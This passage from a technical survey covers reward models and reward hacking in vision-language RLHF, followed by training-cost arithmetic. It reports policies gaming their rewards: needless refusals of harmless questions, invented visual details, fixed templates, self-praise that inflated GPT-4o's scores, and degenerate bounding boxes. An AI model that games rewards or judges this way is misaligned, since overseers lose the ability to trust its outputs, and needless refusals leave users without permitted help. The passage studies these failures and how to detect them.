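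Both measures also failed to predict which judge would choose best among several responses. On chart questions, the share of cases in which a judge picked a visually wrong response ranged from 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 71% for Llama-3.2-Vision. VisualPRM-8B picked one 42% of the time, despite its high scores in the table.

### Mistakes that only the picture reveals

Judges can also identify a visual detail correctly and still fail to use it in their judgments. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave judges a correct response and a copy with the same reasoning but a false visual detail. They also asked each judge directly about the detail.

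Qwen2.5-VL-7B misranked 30.5% of the pairs. In 14.0% of all pairs, it also answered the direct question incorrectly. In the other 16.4%, it answered the question correctly but still failed to prefer the correct response. Judges did more than ten points better when the altered response also contained bad reasoning, which they could notice without the image.

Park and colleagues trained a judge on this kind of alteration. They made two worse versions of each correct response, one with a visual mistake and one with a visual mistake and faulty reasoning, then trained the judge with GRPO, rewarding it for ranking all three in the right order. Its error rate on the visual-only test fell from 23.5% to 14.3%. On a broader benchmark, however, training on pairs from this data gave 64.4% agreement with human verdicts, excluding ties, compared with 64.1% for ordinary preference pairs. The altered data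 seems to help mainly with the weakness it targets.

A convincing explanation can have the same effect on a judge as sound reasoning. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 judges assess the same answers with and without an explanation. The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without an explanation and 29.7% with a plain one. They also rejected fewer correct answers, down from 23.3% to 12.6%, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points.

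When Cai and colleagues replaced the image with a blank for 11 judges, the judges became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in 40 of 44 comparisons, so the image still mattered. The explanations made judges more likely to accept an answer, whether right or wrong. In GRPO, a bonus that every response in a group receives cancels out, but a wrong answer with a persuasive explanation can still score higher than a correct answer without one.

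Among the newest judges in the study, GPT-5.4 rejected 35.4% of wrong answers without explanations and 27.1% with them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro improved slightly, from 61.5% to 67.7%. Newer models can evidently avoid this weakness, but a developer can't assume that a particular one will.

### What a policy learns from a score that ignores the image

Under a KL penalty, the best policy scales the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the reward model ignores the image, this factor is the same whatever the image contains.

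A model might be asked who is riding the motorcycle in two photographs, one showing a woman riding and the other an empty seat. An image-blind reward model might score "a woman" 0.3 higher than "nobody" for both, because photographs paired with this question usually show a rider. With $\beta = 0.1$, this difference multiplies the odds of "a woman" over "nobody" by $e^3$, or about 20.

| Photograph | "A woman" before training | "A woman" after training |
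|---|---|---|
| Woman riding | 90% | 99% |
| Empty seat | 20% | 83% |

The policy still responds to the image, but only because the reference model did. The reward pushes the policy towards whatever answer sounds most likely for the question. It can't correct a mistake about the empty seat because an answer gets the same score with either photograph. The reward could still train the policy to write more clearly, so the responses might seem better to anyone who didn't check them against the photographs.

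In practice, reward models rarely ignore the image entirely, but training can exploit whatever they don't check. *VIG-RL* (2026) describes a policy that inserts pictures into its answers by writing their identifiers. When a VLM judge's score was the only reward, the policy made up identifiers, and its score for choosing the right pictures fell to zero even though its text scored 80.5 for quality. When the reward also included rule-based checks on the pictures, the picture score reached 84.2 on scientific papers.

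A judge that rewards use of the right evidence can also increase reliance on the wrong evidence. Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, studied models that answer questions about the sound in a video. A model can often guess from the picture whether a cello is playing, and a correct guess earns the same answer reward as listening. When Ma and Lin paired pictures and sounds from different clips, the picture influenced the answers about as much as the sound did. Reinforcement learning with judge-based rewards meant to encourage use of the right input increased the picture's influence further.

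To fix this, they trained on the mixed clips, with the correct answer always matching the sound. This cut the picture's share of the influence by 59.9%. The training needed no judge because a model that relied on the picture would often get the mixed clips wrong.

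## How policies raise their reward without doing the task better

When a policy trains for a long time against an imperfect reward, the reward can keep rising while the quality it is supposed to measure levels off or falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

### A peak in the true reward

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need a true reward to compare with the learned one, and human judgements at every stage of training would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained policies against the smaller models and used the gold model to measure how much the policies actually improved. All of the models handled only text.

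The gold score rose at first and later fell. With PPO it closely followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

where KL is the policy's divergence from its starting point, $a$ sets the early gain and $b$ sets how quickly the gain wears off. The true reward peaks at $d^* = e^{a/b-1}$, where it equals $b\,d^*$. By the time the KL divergence is 7.4 times its value at the peak, the whole gain has disappeared.

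Suppose $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.4. The small reward model's own score grows roughly in proportion to $d$, so suppose it is $1.2d$. (These values are illustrative.)

| KL divergence | Reward model's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| 49 | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 12.0 | 0.8 |
| 148 | 14.6 | 0.0 |

The best policy appears at a KL divergence of about 20, although the reward model's score keeps rising after that.

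Gao and colleagues suggest two causes for the shortfall. The first is random error in the reward model's score. If half of the variation in the score is random error, only half of each extra point is real. Simple noise like this would slow the rise in true reward but not reverse it. They attribute most of the fall in true reward to the second cause, which is responses unlike the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout that data, so the reward model keeps giving longer answers higher scores after the extra words have stopped helping.

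Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the true reward of policies trained against them peaked later and higher. Policy size mattered much less, and policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Rafailov and colleagues found that the same formula fits DPO when GPT-4's comparisons are used in place of the true reward, and that its error is half that of a quadratic curve. Those models were also text-only.

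### What a KL penalty can prevent

A KL penalty can stop the policy before it moves far past the peak in true reward. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it worked only like early stopping. When policies had moved the same distance, those trained with a penalty scored higher on the reward model but had no measurable improvement in true reward, whatever the penalty's strength. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

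The penalty is also much better at preventing bizarre responses, which the reference model rarely produces, than at preventing the overuse of ordinary ones. If the reference model writes a certain string of gibberish once in a billion attempts, a policy that always writes it has a KL divergence of about 20.7. If the reference model already refuses one question in five, a policy that refuses every question has a divergence of only 1.6. With a coefficient of 0.04, the penalty subtracts 0.83 points of reward for the gibberish and 0.06 for the constant refusal.

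### Rewards for refusing, matching words and naming objects

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues report that refusal is the main shortcut in VLMs. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. They used supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO with eight responses per question and a KL coefficient of 0.04.

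Their outcome-only reward depends on the type of question and on whether the response contains a phrase such as "I cannot".

| Type of question | Score for refusing | Score for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

A wrong answer to a harmless question scores as well as a right one, apart from small adjustments for length and repetition. The scores also favour refusal when the policy is unsure whether a question is risky. If the chance that a question is risky is $p$, refusing earns $3p - 1.5(1-p)$ on average and answering earns the negative of that, so refusing is better once $p$ exceeds one third. The basic training set had 234 risky questions (36%) and 415 harmless ones, so a policy that could not tell them apart would do best by refusing everything.

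The answer-aware reward gives less weight to these scores and makes refusing an ambiguous question slightly costly. It also compares the response with a reference answer:

$$k = 3\sqrt{c}$$

Here $c$ is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response. A response with a quarter of those words gets 1.5 points, half the maximum. This reward still does not check the image.

The evidence-aware reward adds a bonus for naming things in the image and a penalty for unsupported words:

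$$0.5 \times 1.5\sqrt{\frac{n}{N}} \;-\; 0.8 \times 2u$$

A large VLM, Qwen3.5-397B, prepared a list of $N$ visible things for each image, with $N$ about 19 on average. The response names $n$ of these things, and $u$ is the share of the response's content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference answer.

Suppose a response to a harmless question has ten content words, four of them unsupported, and names none of the 19 items on a list. If the policy adds five single-word items from the list, the bonus rises from 0 to 0.38. The penalty also shrinks, from 0.64 to 0.43, because the same four unsupported words are now a smaller share of the response's content words. After a small deduction for length, the reward is about 0.55 higher, although the original answer is no better.

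### How the study measures hacking

After training, Yao and colleagues used another VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, to judge whether each response had really done the task. They gave it the image, the question, its risk label and the reference answer along with the response. They report four measures.

- The reward hacking rate is the share of the trained policy's responses that the judge labels as hacking.
- The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share, but only among questions where the response earns a higher training reward than the fine-tuned model's response.
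- The reward-oracle gap is the average change in quality after reinforcement learning, on a scale from 0 to 10.
- The worse rate is the share of questions on which the quality score fell.

Suppose the judge labels 40 of 100 responses as hacking, and 60 earn more reward than before. If 30 of those 60 are hacks, the reward hacking rate is 40% and the newly rewarded failure rate is 50%. The gains in reward then go disproportionately to bad responses.

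Yao and colleagues found this pattern in several settings and conclude that reinforcement learning creates new failures. The measure alone can't establish that, because the fine-tuned model may already have been hacking on the same questions. The fall in quality scores is better evidence. With the outcome-only reward, the 2-billion-parameter model's responses scored 0.98 points lower on average after reinforcement learning than before.

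### Refusals, invented evidence and templates

The study describes three kinds of reward hacking. Decision hacking is needless refusal, such as declining to say which knife in a kitchen photo is for bread. In evidence hacking, the policy invents visual details or lists objects without using them. For example, one response answers a question about a chart correctly but cites details that are not in the chart. In reward-form hacking, the policy uses a fixed template that scores well whatever the question.

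A single response can both give a stock refusal and name an object without explaining why the question is dangerous. The instructions for one of the study's judges warn about responses such as "I cannot assist. The image contains knives."

Models also exploit the rewards for other visual tasks. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes models that locate objects by drawing boxes around them, but shrink the boxes to a single pixel or stretch them over the whole image. This raises their hit rate without making them better at finding objects. Other models make up arithmetic that happens to produce the right answer, or repeat the question's premises so that the response looks carefully reasoned.

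### Results by model size and reward

The table gives the reward hacking rate on 320 questions that were clearly harmless or clearly risky.

| Size of policy | Outcome-only reward | Answer-aware reward | Answer-aware reward with keyword evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less, but with the outcome-only reward, increasing model size beyond 8 billion parameters brought little further improvement. The 32B model still gave worse responses than its fine-tuned version on 54.9% of questions, and its average quality was 0.64 points lower.

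The better, answer-aware reward changed the direction of training, and average quality rose at every model size, by 0.01 to 0.48 points. But many individual answers got worse, and even the 32B model did worse on 26.4% of questions.

Adding ambiguous questions to training and testing raised the hacking rate. For the 2B model, it rose from 42.6% to 48.1% with the outcome-only reward and from 27.7% to 36.7% with keyword evidence. The outcome-only reward gives 1.5 points more for refusing an ambiguous question than for answering it, which explains the increase under that reward.

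Hacking was slightly more common at all four model sizes when visual evidence was rewarded. At 2B the difference is about seven responses out of 320, which could be chance, but a real effect is likely because the increase appears at every size. One would also expect an increase because the policy can earn the bonus by listing objects.

The researchers then tried a stronger check on questions about charts, using Qwen3-VL-235B during training to test whether each response's claims matched the image. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only when the check is reliable.

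That is plausible, but the comparison changes both the task and the check. Hacking was already much rarer on charts, where the same model supplied the reward and measured the result, so the policy may partly have learned to score well with that particular model. A cleaner experiment would use both checks on the same questions and grade the responses with a third model.

On the chart questions, with a reward for format alone, the training reward rose 4.7-fold, while accuracy was only 1.1 times its original level.

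### GRPO, RLOO and DAPO under an extreme reward

To compare algorithms, Yao and colleagues used a deliberately bad reward. The exact phrase "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" earned 5 points, other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned 1, and everything else lost 1. Long responses lost more. The reward did not depend on whether the question was dangerous.

| Algorithm | Hacking rate |
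|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% across sizes |
| RLOO | 67–68% across sizes |
| DAPO, 2B | 67.2% |
| DAPO, 4B | 48.5% |
| DAPO, 8B | 45.5% |

The difference between GRPO and RLOO comes partly from how they scale rewards. If one response in a group of eight uses the exact phrase and the other seven earn −1, its advantage is 6 under RLOO and 2.65 under GRPO, so the template can spread faster under RLOO.

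The paper recommends GRPO when developers are unsure of their reward. But the only way to earn a high reward in this experiment was to hack, so an algorithm that learned more slowly would look safer. RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest. GRPO's advantage might shrink with longer training, and with a good reward, its slower learning would be a disadvantage. Comparing the policies at equal levels of training reward would be a better test.

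The explanation for DAPO is also uncertain. The researchers credit its separate upper and lower clipping limits, which they think let larger models keep their responses varied, but their published settings for DAPO list only one limit, 0.2.

### How far these results reach

These rewards were based on fixed phrases, word lists and, in the chart experiment, a VLM judge, rather than a model fitted to human preferences. Yao and colleagues avoid the term RLHF for this reason, though they expect the same problem wherever a reward is imperfect. Their results show that policies exploit simple, faulty rewards, but not how often a policy would exploit a carefully trained reward model.

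The results also depend on a single judge model, which belongs to the same Qwen3-VL family as the policies. The researchers acknowledge that the hacking rates may reflect its biases. Four of the five signs of hacking listed in the judge's instructions concern refusals or excessive caution, so the main figures mostly measure needless refusal. The judge might not count an answer with an invented visual detail as hacking.

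### Self-praise and other exploits of learned rewards

*Generative RLHF-V* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case of a VLM exploiting a learned reward. Its reward model compares two responses to the same image and prompt, writes down its criteria and scores each response. It was trained on preference pairs, with a reward of +1 for scoring the preferred response higher and −1 otherwise. During policy training, it compares every pair of responses in a group, and each response's reward is its average score.

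The researchers normally trained both the reward model and the policy for two passes through the data. When they increased this to five, the policy began to praise its own answers. After identifying Diamond Head in Hawaii, it added that its answer "meets the highest standards of accuracy and completeness". The table shows the results for Qwen2-VL-7B.

| Benchmark | Before training | Two passes | Five passes |
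|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench | 81.3 | 103.6 | 113.3 |
| LLaVA-Bench Wilder | 61.8 | 72.0 | 73.7 |
| MIA-Bench | 52.6 | 62.3 | 58.7 |
| MM-Vet | 60.3 | 63.9 | 58.5 |
| MM-Vet v2 | 53.0 | 59.1 | 50.9 |

The over-trained policy got its highest scores on the two LLaVA benchmarks, where a judge compares the policy's answer with another answer. It did worse than the normally trained policy on the other three benchmarks, and on both versions of MM-Vet it fell below its starting point. GPT-4o, the judge, tended to repeat the policy's praise in its own assessment. When the researchers removed the praise by hand and had the answers graded again, the over-trained policy scored below the normal one.

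Zhou and colleagues suspect that over-training damaged the reward model's ability to read text in images, making it rely more on what the policy had written. They did not test this separately. They also over-trained the reward model and the policy together, so the experiment can't show which caused the self-praise.

Captioning policies exploit similar weaknesses. *CapRL* (2025) and its successor *CapRL++* (2026) describe VLM judges that favour long or short captions. A policy can raise its reward from such a judge by changing caption length, and the training curves become unstable. LLaVA-RLHF's longer answers were an early sign of this problem. *Re$^3$Cap* (2026) warns that policies can also exploit scores from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image and a text match, because these scores are a poor measure of how the objects in a picture relate to each other.

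A simulator makes this kind of exploitation easier to detect because it can check whether the task was done. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a VLM watched a simulated robot and judged whether the robot had finished tasks such as fitting a nut. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the robot never succeeded. The VLM served only as the judge here, and the policy being trained was a robot controller.

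### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and uses the average or lowest score as the reward. Suppose one reward model gives 3.0 to a caption that repeats "the motorcycle is red", while two others give it 0.2 and 0.3. Using the lowest score removes most of the incentive to repeat. This works only if the reward models make different mistakes. If all three score long answers too highly, the lowest score will also be too high.

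*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites earlier research in which ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation. Yao and colleagues cite work on image generators in which ensembles helped only partly. The closest result for VLMs comes from BaseReward's developers, who averaged its scores with those of a second reward model and got a small gain in benchmark accuracy. That gain doesn't show that the pair would be harder for a policy to exploit.

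### Limiting the influence of a learned reward

Reward shaping changes how a score affects training. A developer can cap the reward, for example, or make each extra point worth less than the one before. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SophiaVL-R1*, measured the effect of a different approach, which combines a check of the final answer with a learned "thinking reward" for the quality of the reasoning:

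$$R_i = R_i^{\text{answer}} + \gamma\,\alpha\,e^{-s/T}\,R_i^{\text{thinking}}, \qquad \gamma = \min\left(1,\; e^{\mu_c-\mu_w}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the basic weight of the thinking reward, $s$ is the current training step and $T$ is the total number of steps. $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ are the average thinking rewards of the correct and incorrect responses to the same question. If the incorrect responses average 0.8 and the correct ones 0.5, the thinking reward is probably unreliable for that question, and $\gamma$ reduces its weight to 74%. The other factor reduces the weight gradually during training, to 37% by the last step.

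| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista | MathVerse | MMMU | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with answer checks only | 69.9 | 45.3 | 58.0 | 87.2 |
| Thinking reward at full weight | 67.4 | 46.3 | 56.7 | 86.3 |
| Influence reduced over time | 70.2 | 47.8 | 60.0 | 87.8 |
| Reduced over time and by $\gamma$ | 71.3 | 48.8 | 61.3 | 88.5 |

At full weight, the learned reward made the policy worse than plain GRPO on five of the seven benchmarks in the study, including three of the four shown here. With both adjustments, the reward became useful. This is good evidence that limiting an unreliable reward can help, but it is less certain why the reward lowered scores at full weight. Fan and colleagues suggest that the policy over-exploited the thinking reward. Errors in the reward could also have lowered the scores even if the policy never learned to exploit them.

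### New preference data

New preference data can correct a reward model after the policy's responses have changed. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that if training covers the same distance $d$ in $k$ stages, with a new reward model for each, the final true reward rises by $b\,d\log k$. In the earlier example, four stages would raise the true reward at a KL divergence of 100 from 0.8 to 6.3.

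That prediction is probably too optimistic, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. It assumes that every new reward model follows the same curve and that the distances covered in each stage add up. New data also would not change the part of the shortfall caused by noise.

Collecting more preference data before training begins brings slower gains. Aouad and colleagues fitted text-only reward models to up to 300,000 comparisons and found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

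$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. If the amount of data is the limit, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 12%. The formula also suggests that a developer should let the policy move further when there is more data, but only in proportion to the logarithm of $M$.

For VLMs, the evidence that new preference data helps comes mostly from DPO and from choosing among finished responses. LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated much less when its preference pairs contained its own responses, and a reward model trained on a policy's own captions was better at choosing among them. Those experiments did not refit a reward model during PPO or GRPO. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn in their survey that a policy and an automatic judge that learn from each other can end up making the same mistakes, so some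 outside preference data is still necessary.

### Detectors and separate judges

Another approach is to watch for exploitation during training. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one policy to find weaknesses in a fixed reward model, and a second network, the auditor, to recognise the resulting responses from the reward model's internal vectors. They found that a policy trained to game coding tasks also became more likely to flatter users, although it received no reward for flattery. An auditor trained in one area also helped suppress exploits in others. This would be useful if it holds for VLMs, since developers can't anticipate every exploit.

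The simplest way to detect reward hacking is to score the outputs with a separate judge that isn't used in training. This worked in the text-only mathematics experiments, where GPT-4o's scores stayed level while the training judge's rewards jumped. In *Generative RLHF-V*, however, self-praise inflated GPT-4o's scores as well as the reward model's. The researchers exposed the problem by removing the praise, which they could do only because they already knew what to remove.

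A judge from another company may offer little protection if the same text also inflates its scores. It helps more to give the judge information that the policy can't influence, such as a reference answer or a simulator's record of what happened.

In *CapRL*, a language model that can't access the image answers multiple-choice questions about it using only the policy's caption, and the reward is the share it gets right. If a question asks about the colour of a frisbee, the caption has to mention a red frisbee to help the model answer, and a sentence praising the caption's accuracy doesn't help. The policy could still add false details without lowering its reward if none of the questions cover them.

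## What the reward model and the critic cost

Ensembles, separate judges and new preference data all add to the cost of RLHF, which its detractors already consider too high. They usually complain about the number of networks in memory, but developers also pay for labels, computation at every step and the engineering that keeps a run going. The reward model accounts for a different share of each of these costs.

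In the smaller version of LLaVA-RLHF, the policy has 7 billion parameters and the reward model has 13 billion. Sun and colleagues initialized the critic from the reward model, so the critic also has 13 billion parameters. The *LLaVA-RLHF* code repository lists eight A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

### Labels and reward-model training

The 10,000 human comparisons cost $3,000, or 30 cents each. DPO drops the reward model but still has this expense because it also needs preference pairs, although RLHF-V used only 1,400 corrected responses. Rule-based rewards need known answers instead of preference pairs.

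Fitting the reward model to so few labels takes little computation. A network performs about 2 operations per parameter to process a token and about 6 to train on it. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) uses these counts for a text-only model. An image in LLaVA has 576 tokens. If the prompt and response add 300, training a 13B model on one response takes 6 × 13 billion × 876, or 68 trillion operations. One pass through 10,000 pairs, or 20,000 responses, takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second. At 30% of that speed, the job takes about 4 GPU-hours, or $8 at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour.

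Newer reward models take far more compute to train. By the same arithmetic, one pass through BaseReward's 2.8 million pairs would take a 7B model about 600 GPU-hours. At 30 cents each, human labels for that many pairs would cost $840,000, which helps explain why models now do so much of the labelling. A developer can spread the compute and labelling costs by using one reward model to train several policies.

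### Memory for full fine-tuning

A frozen network takes 2 bytes of memory per parameter, because only its weights are stored. Training a network takes about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weights, 2 for their gradients, 4 for a more precise copy of the weights, and 8 for the two running averages kept by Adam, the usual optimiser.

| Network in LLaVA-RLHF | Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
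|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 7B | 16 | 112 GB |
| Critic | 13B | 16 | 208 GB |
| Reward model | 13B | 2 | 26 GB |
| Reference model | 7B | 2 | 14 GB |
| Total | | | 360 GB |

GRPO with the same reward model would need 152 GB. GRPO with rules would need 126 GB, the same as DPO. Switching from PPO to GRPO with rules would save 234 GB, of which 208 GB (89%) comes from removing the critic. The reward model accounts for only 7% of PPO's total.

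The critic's size is partly due to the reward model. If both had 7 billion parameters, PPO would need 252 GB instead of 360, but the larger reward model accounted for most of the policy's gain on LLaVA-Bench. With four networks of equal size, the critic takes 44% of the memory, which agrees with the estimate in *What Broke &amp; Why* that removing it frees close to half.

These totals leave out activations (the intermediate results that training must store for each token), the vision encoder, temporary buffers and the cache that builds up during generation. All except the encoder grow with the length or number of responses.

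Duplicate copies use even more memory. *ARS-VLM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) itemises what each of the four training GPUs holds in memory when training Qwen3-VL-8B using GRPO with rule-based rewards.

| Contents of each training GPU | Memory |
|---|---|
| Policy weights | 16.3 GB |
| Reference model | 15.6 GB |
| A quarter of the gradients | 7.8 GB |
| A quarter of the precise weights | 7.8 GB |
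| A quarter of Adam's averages | 15.6 GB |
| Total | 63.1 GB |

The four GPUs hold 252 GB in total, or about 156 GB without the duplicates. Gradients take 4 bytes per parameter here, which brings the memory needed to 18 bytes per parameter. Four more GPUs generate the responses, and each needs its own copy of the policy. An estimate such as 126 GB is therefore a minimum.

Wang, Lin and colleagues also tested a method that doesn't use gradients. It makes random changes to the weights and keeps the directions that raise the reward, so each GPU needs only 16.3 GB for the model. Accuracy across seven benchmarks was 75.4%, compared with 75.3% for GRPO, but each step needed 1,024 responses instead of 128.

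### Adapters and shared weights

LLaVA-RLHF did not need 360 GB because Sun and colleagues trained adapters. Their method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices beside it:

$$W' = W + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{m\times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times n}$$

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million parameters. LoRA with $r = 64$, the value in LLaVA-RLHF, trains 0.5 million. Over the whole network, LoRA trains about 160 million parameters for the 7B model and 250 million for the 13B model. At 16 bytes each, these take 2.6 GB and 4.0 GB.

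Sun and colleagues write that they used LoRA to fit all four networks on one GPU. Four separate sets of frozen weights plus the adapters would take 87 GB, slightly more than the GPU can hold. But the policy and the reference model can share one set of 7B weights, with the policy's adapter switched off to get the reference model's probabilities. The critic and the reward model can share the 13B weights in the same way.

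| Method | Full fine-tuning | Adapters, separate weights | Adapters, shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 360 GB | 87 GB | 47 GB |
| GRPO with the reward model | 152 GB | 57 GB | 43 GB |
| GRPO with rules, or DPO | 126 GB | 31 GB | 17 GB |

The critic uses the most memory under full fine-tuning, but it adds very little when it shares the 13B weights with the reward model. Removing the critic then saves only 4 GB, because the reward model still needs those weights. Removing the reward model as well saves another 26 GB.

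*Crystal* (2023) took sharing further in a text-only question-answering system, using one network as policy, critic and reward model, and a second copy for the KL penalty. This design used less memory and trained faster than an earlier system with separate networks, but the reward model changed whenever the policy did.

### Computation for one response

Adapters do much less to reduce computation. The next table shows the computation PPO needs for one response under full fine-tuning, again with 576 image tokens and 300 text tokens.

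| Work | Trillion operations |
|---|---|
| Policy writes the response | 12 |
| Reference model computes its probabilities | 12 |
| Reward model scores it | 23 |
| Critic predicts the reward at each token | 23 |
| Training the policy | 37 |
| Training the critic | 68 |
| Total | 175 |

The critic takes 52% of the computation and the reward model 13%. When the two are the same size, the critic always uses at least four times as much computation, because it needs 2 operations per parameter for prediction and another 6 for training, while the reward model needs only 2. The gap widens if PPO makes several passes over each batch. Removing the critic lowers the total to 84 trillion operations, of which the reward model takes 27%. Replacing the reward model with rules as well lowers it to 61 trillion.

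Training with an adapter still takes about 4 operations per parameter, down from 6, because the gradient has to pass back through the frozen weights. This reduces PPO's total by only a fifth, to 140 trillion operations, while adapters and sharing together reduce its memory use by 87%.

LLaVA-RLHF trained for about 500 steps with 512 responses each. At 140 trillion operations per response and 30% of an A100's top speed, the run would take about 107 GPU-hours, or 13 hours on eight GPUs. The reward model would account for about 17 of those GPU-hours and the critic for about 52. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost a little over $200, less than a tenth of the price of the labels.

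This rough figure omits the vision encoder and the compute used to compare tokens with one another, and it assumes that writing a response is no slower than reading one. It also assumes that the 7B policy processes as many image tokens as the reward model, although the policy's images had a lower resolution.

### Several responses, larger images and written judgements

With eight responses to a prompt and a 13B reward model, GRPO needs 673 trillion operations, almost four times as many as PPO needs for a single response. For a fixed total of 512 responses, however, GRPO needs about half as many operations as PPO and covers 64 prompts instead of 512.

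Some of that work is wasted on groups in which every response earns the same reward. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), which compares PPO and GRPO on text-only tasks, leaves these groups out of GRPO's training cost, although the developer still has to generate and score their responses.

Larger images increase the computation every network needs. Qwen2.5-VL uses about one token for each block of 28 by 28 pixels, so an image of 1,792 by 1,344 pixels has 3,072 tokens. Scoring one response to it with a 13B reward model takes 88 trillion operations instead of 23 trillion. A video with 64 frames of 256 tokens each raises the figure to 434 trillion. A text check takes the same computation at any image size, so using rules instead of a reward model saves more as images get larger.

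An ordinary reward model also processes the image again for every response. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) put all the responses after a single copy of the image and score them together. For a 576-token image, a 50-token prompt and four 250-token responses, separate scoring processes 3,504 tokens and joint scoring processes 1,626, less than half as many. With a 3,072-token image, separate scoring processes 3.3 times as many tokens as joint scoring. In tests with four responses, joint scoring was up to 3.9 times faster and used up to 4 times fewer operations.

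Joint scoring gave the reward model higher average accuracy on six benchmarks than separate scoring did. The averages were 64.8% and 54.0% when both models started from Molmo2-4B, and 65.1% and 63.0% when they started from Qwen3-VL-4B, although separate scoring did better on three of the six benchmarks with Qwen3-VL-4B. GRPO was also more stable with the joint reward model, while runs with separate scoring often failed to converge. The joint model's higher accuracy may partly explain the difference in stability.

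Comparing two responses takes more tokens than scoring one. The reward model in the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) compares each response with a reference answer, then repeats the comparison with the order reversed to cancel any bias toward the first position. With the same lengths as before, this takes 2,252 tokens per response instead of 876.

A judge that writes out its reasoning is slower still. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that a 7B scalar reward model for text takes 0.015 seconds on two H100 GPUs. A 7B judge reads about 14 GB of weights from memory for every token it writes, which takes an H100 at least 4 milliseconds. A 500-token judgement therefore takes at least 2 seconds, though the GPU can work on many judgements at once. *Think Twice* argues that training can continue while the judge writes, which hides the delay, but the judge still occupies GPUs. *Judging in Latent Space*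 (2026) tries to make judging faster by replacing the written reasoning with a sequence of internal vectors.

### Measured training costs

*Unlocking the Critic* is the best check on these estimates because it measured the critic separately. It trained a text-only 4B policy on eight A100s, first with ordinary PPO and then with a critic trained beforehand and kept frozen.

| Measurement | Critic in training | Critic frozen |
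|---|---|---|
| Time per step | 582 seconds | 421 seconds |
| Peak memory reserved per GPU | 32.4 GB | 23.0 GB |
| GPU-hours for 300 steps | 388 | 281 |

The critic and the policy were the same size, so training each should take the same time. Training the critic took 151 seconds and training the policy took 160. Based on the byte counts, freezing the critic should save 7.0 GB per GPU. The actual saving was 9.4 GB because freezing also removed the critic's activations from memory.

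The operation counts predict the time for a whole step less accurately. The two updates and two shorter passes should take about 417 seconds, which leaves about 165 seconds for generation and everything else. Generation should take about 53 seconds based on its operation count alone. Training the critic therefore took 26% of the step, a smaller share than the counts imply.

Freezing the critic saves 107 GPU-hours per run, but training it beforehand took 901. It would take nine runs to save that much, although the same training also produced the starting policy. Preparing a critic can take much less compute. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, pretraining one took about 0.5 GPU-hours for mathematics and about 50 for agents that work in a computer terminal.

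Recent VLM runs give totals without separating the networks.

| Policy | Hardware | GPU-hours per run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (*Spatial-IQ*) | 32 GB200 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (*Spatial-IQ*) | 32 GB200 | 134 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (*Context-Aware RL*) | 4 H200 | 240 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (*Context-Aware RL*) | 4 H200 | 288 |

The first two come from *Spatial-IQ* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, and the others from *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026). The estimate of 107 GPU-hours for LLaVA-RLHF is of the same order of magnitude, but this is only a loose check because these GPUs are much faster than an A100 and the tasks differ. In *Spatial-IQ*, the larger policy has more than four times as many parameters as the smaller one but took only 1.6 times as long, so parameter counts can be a poor guide to running time.

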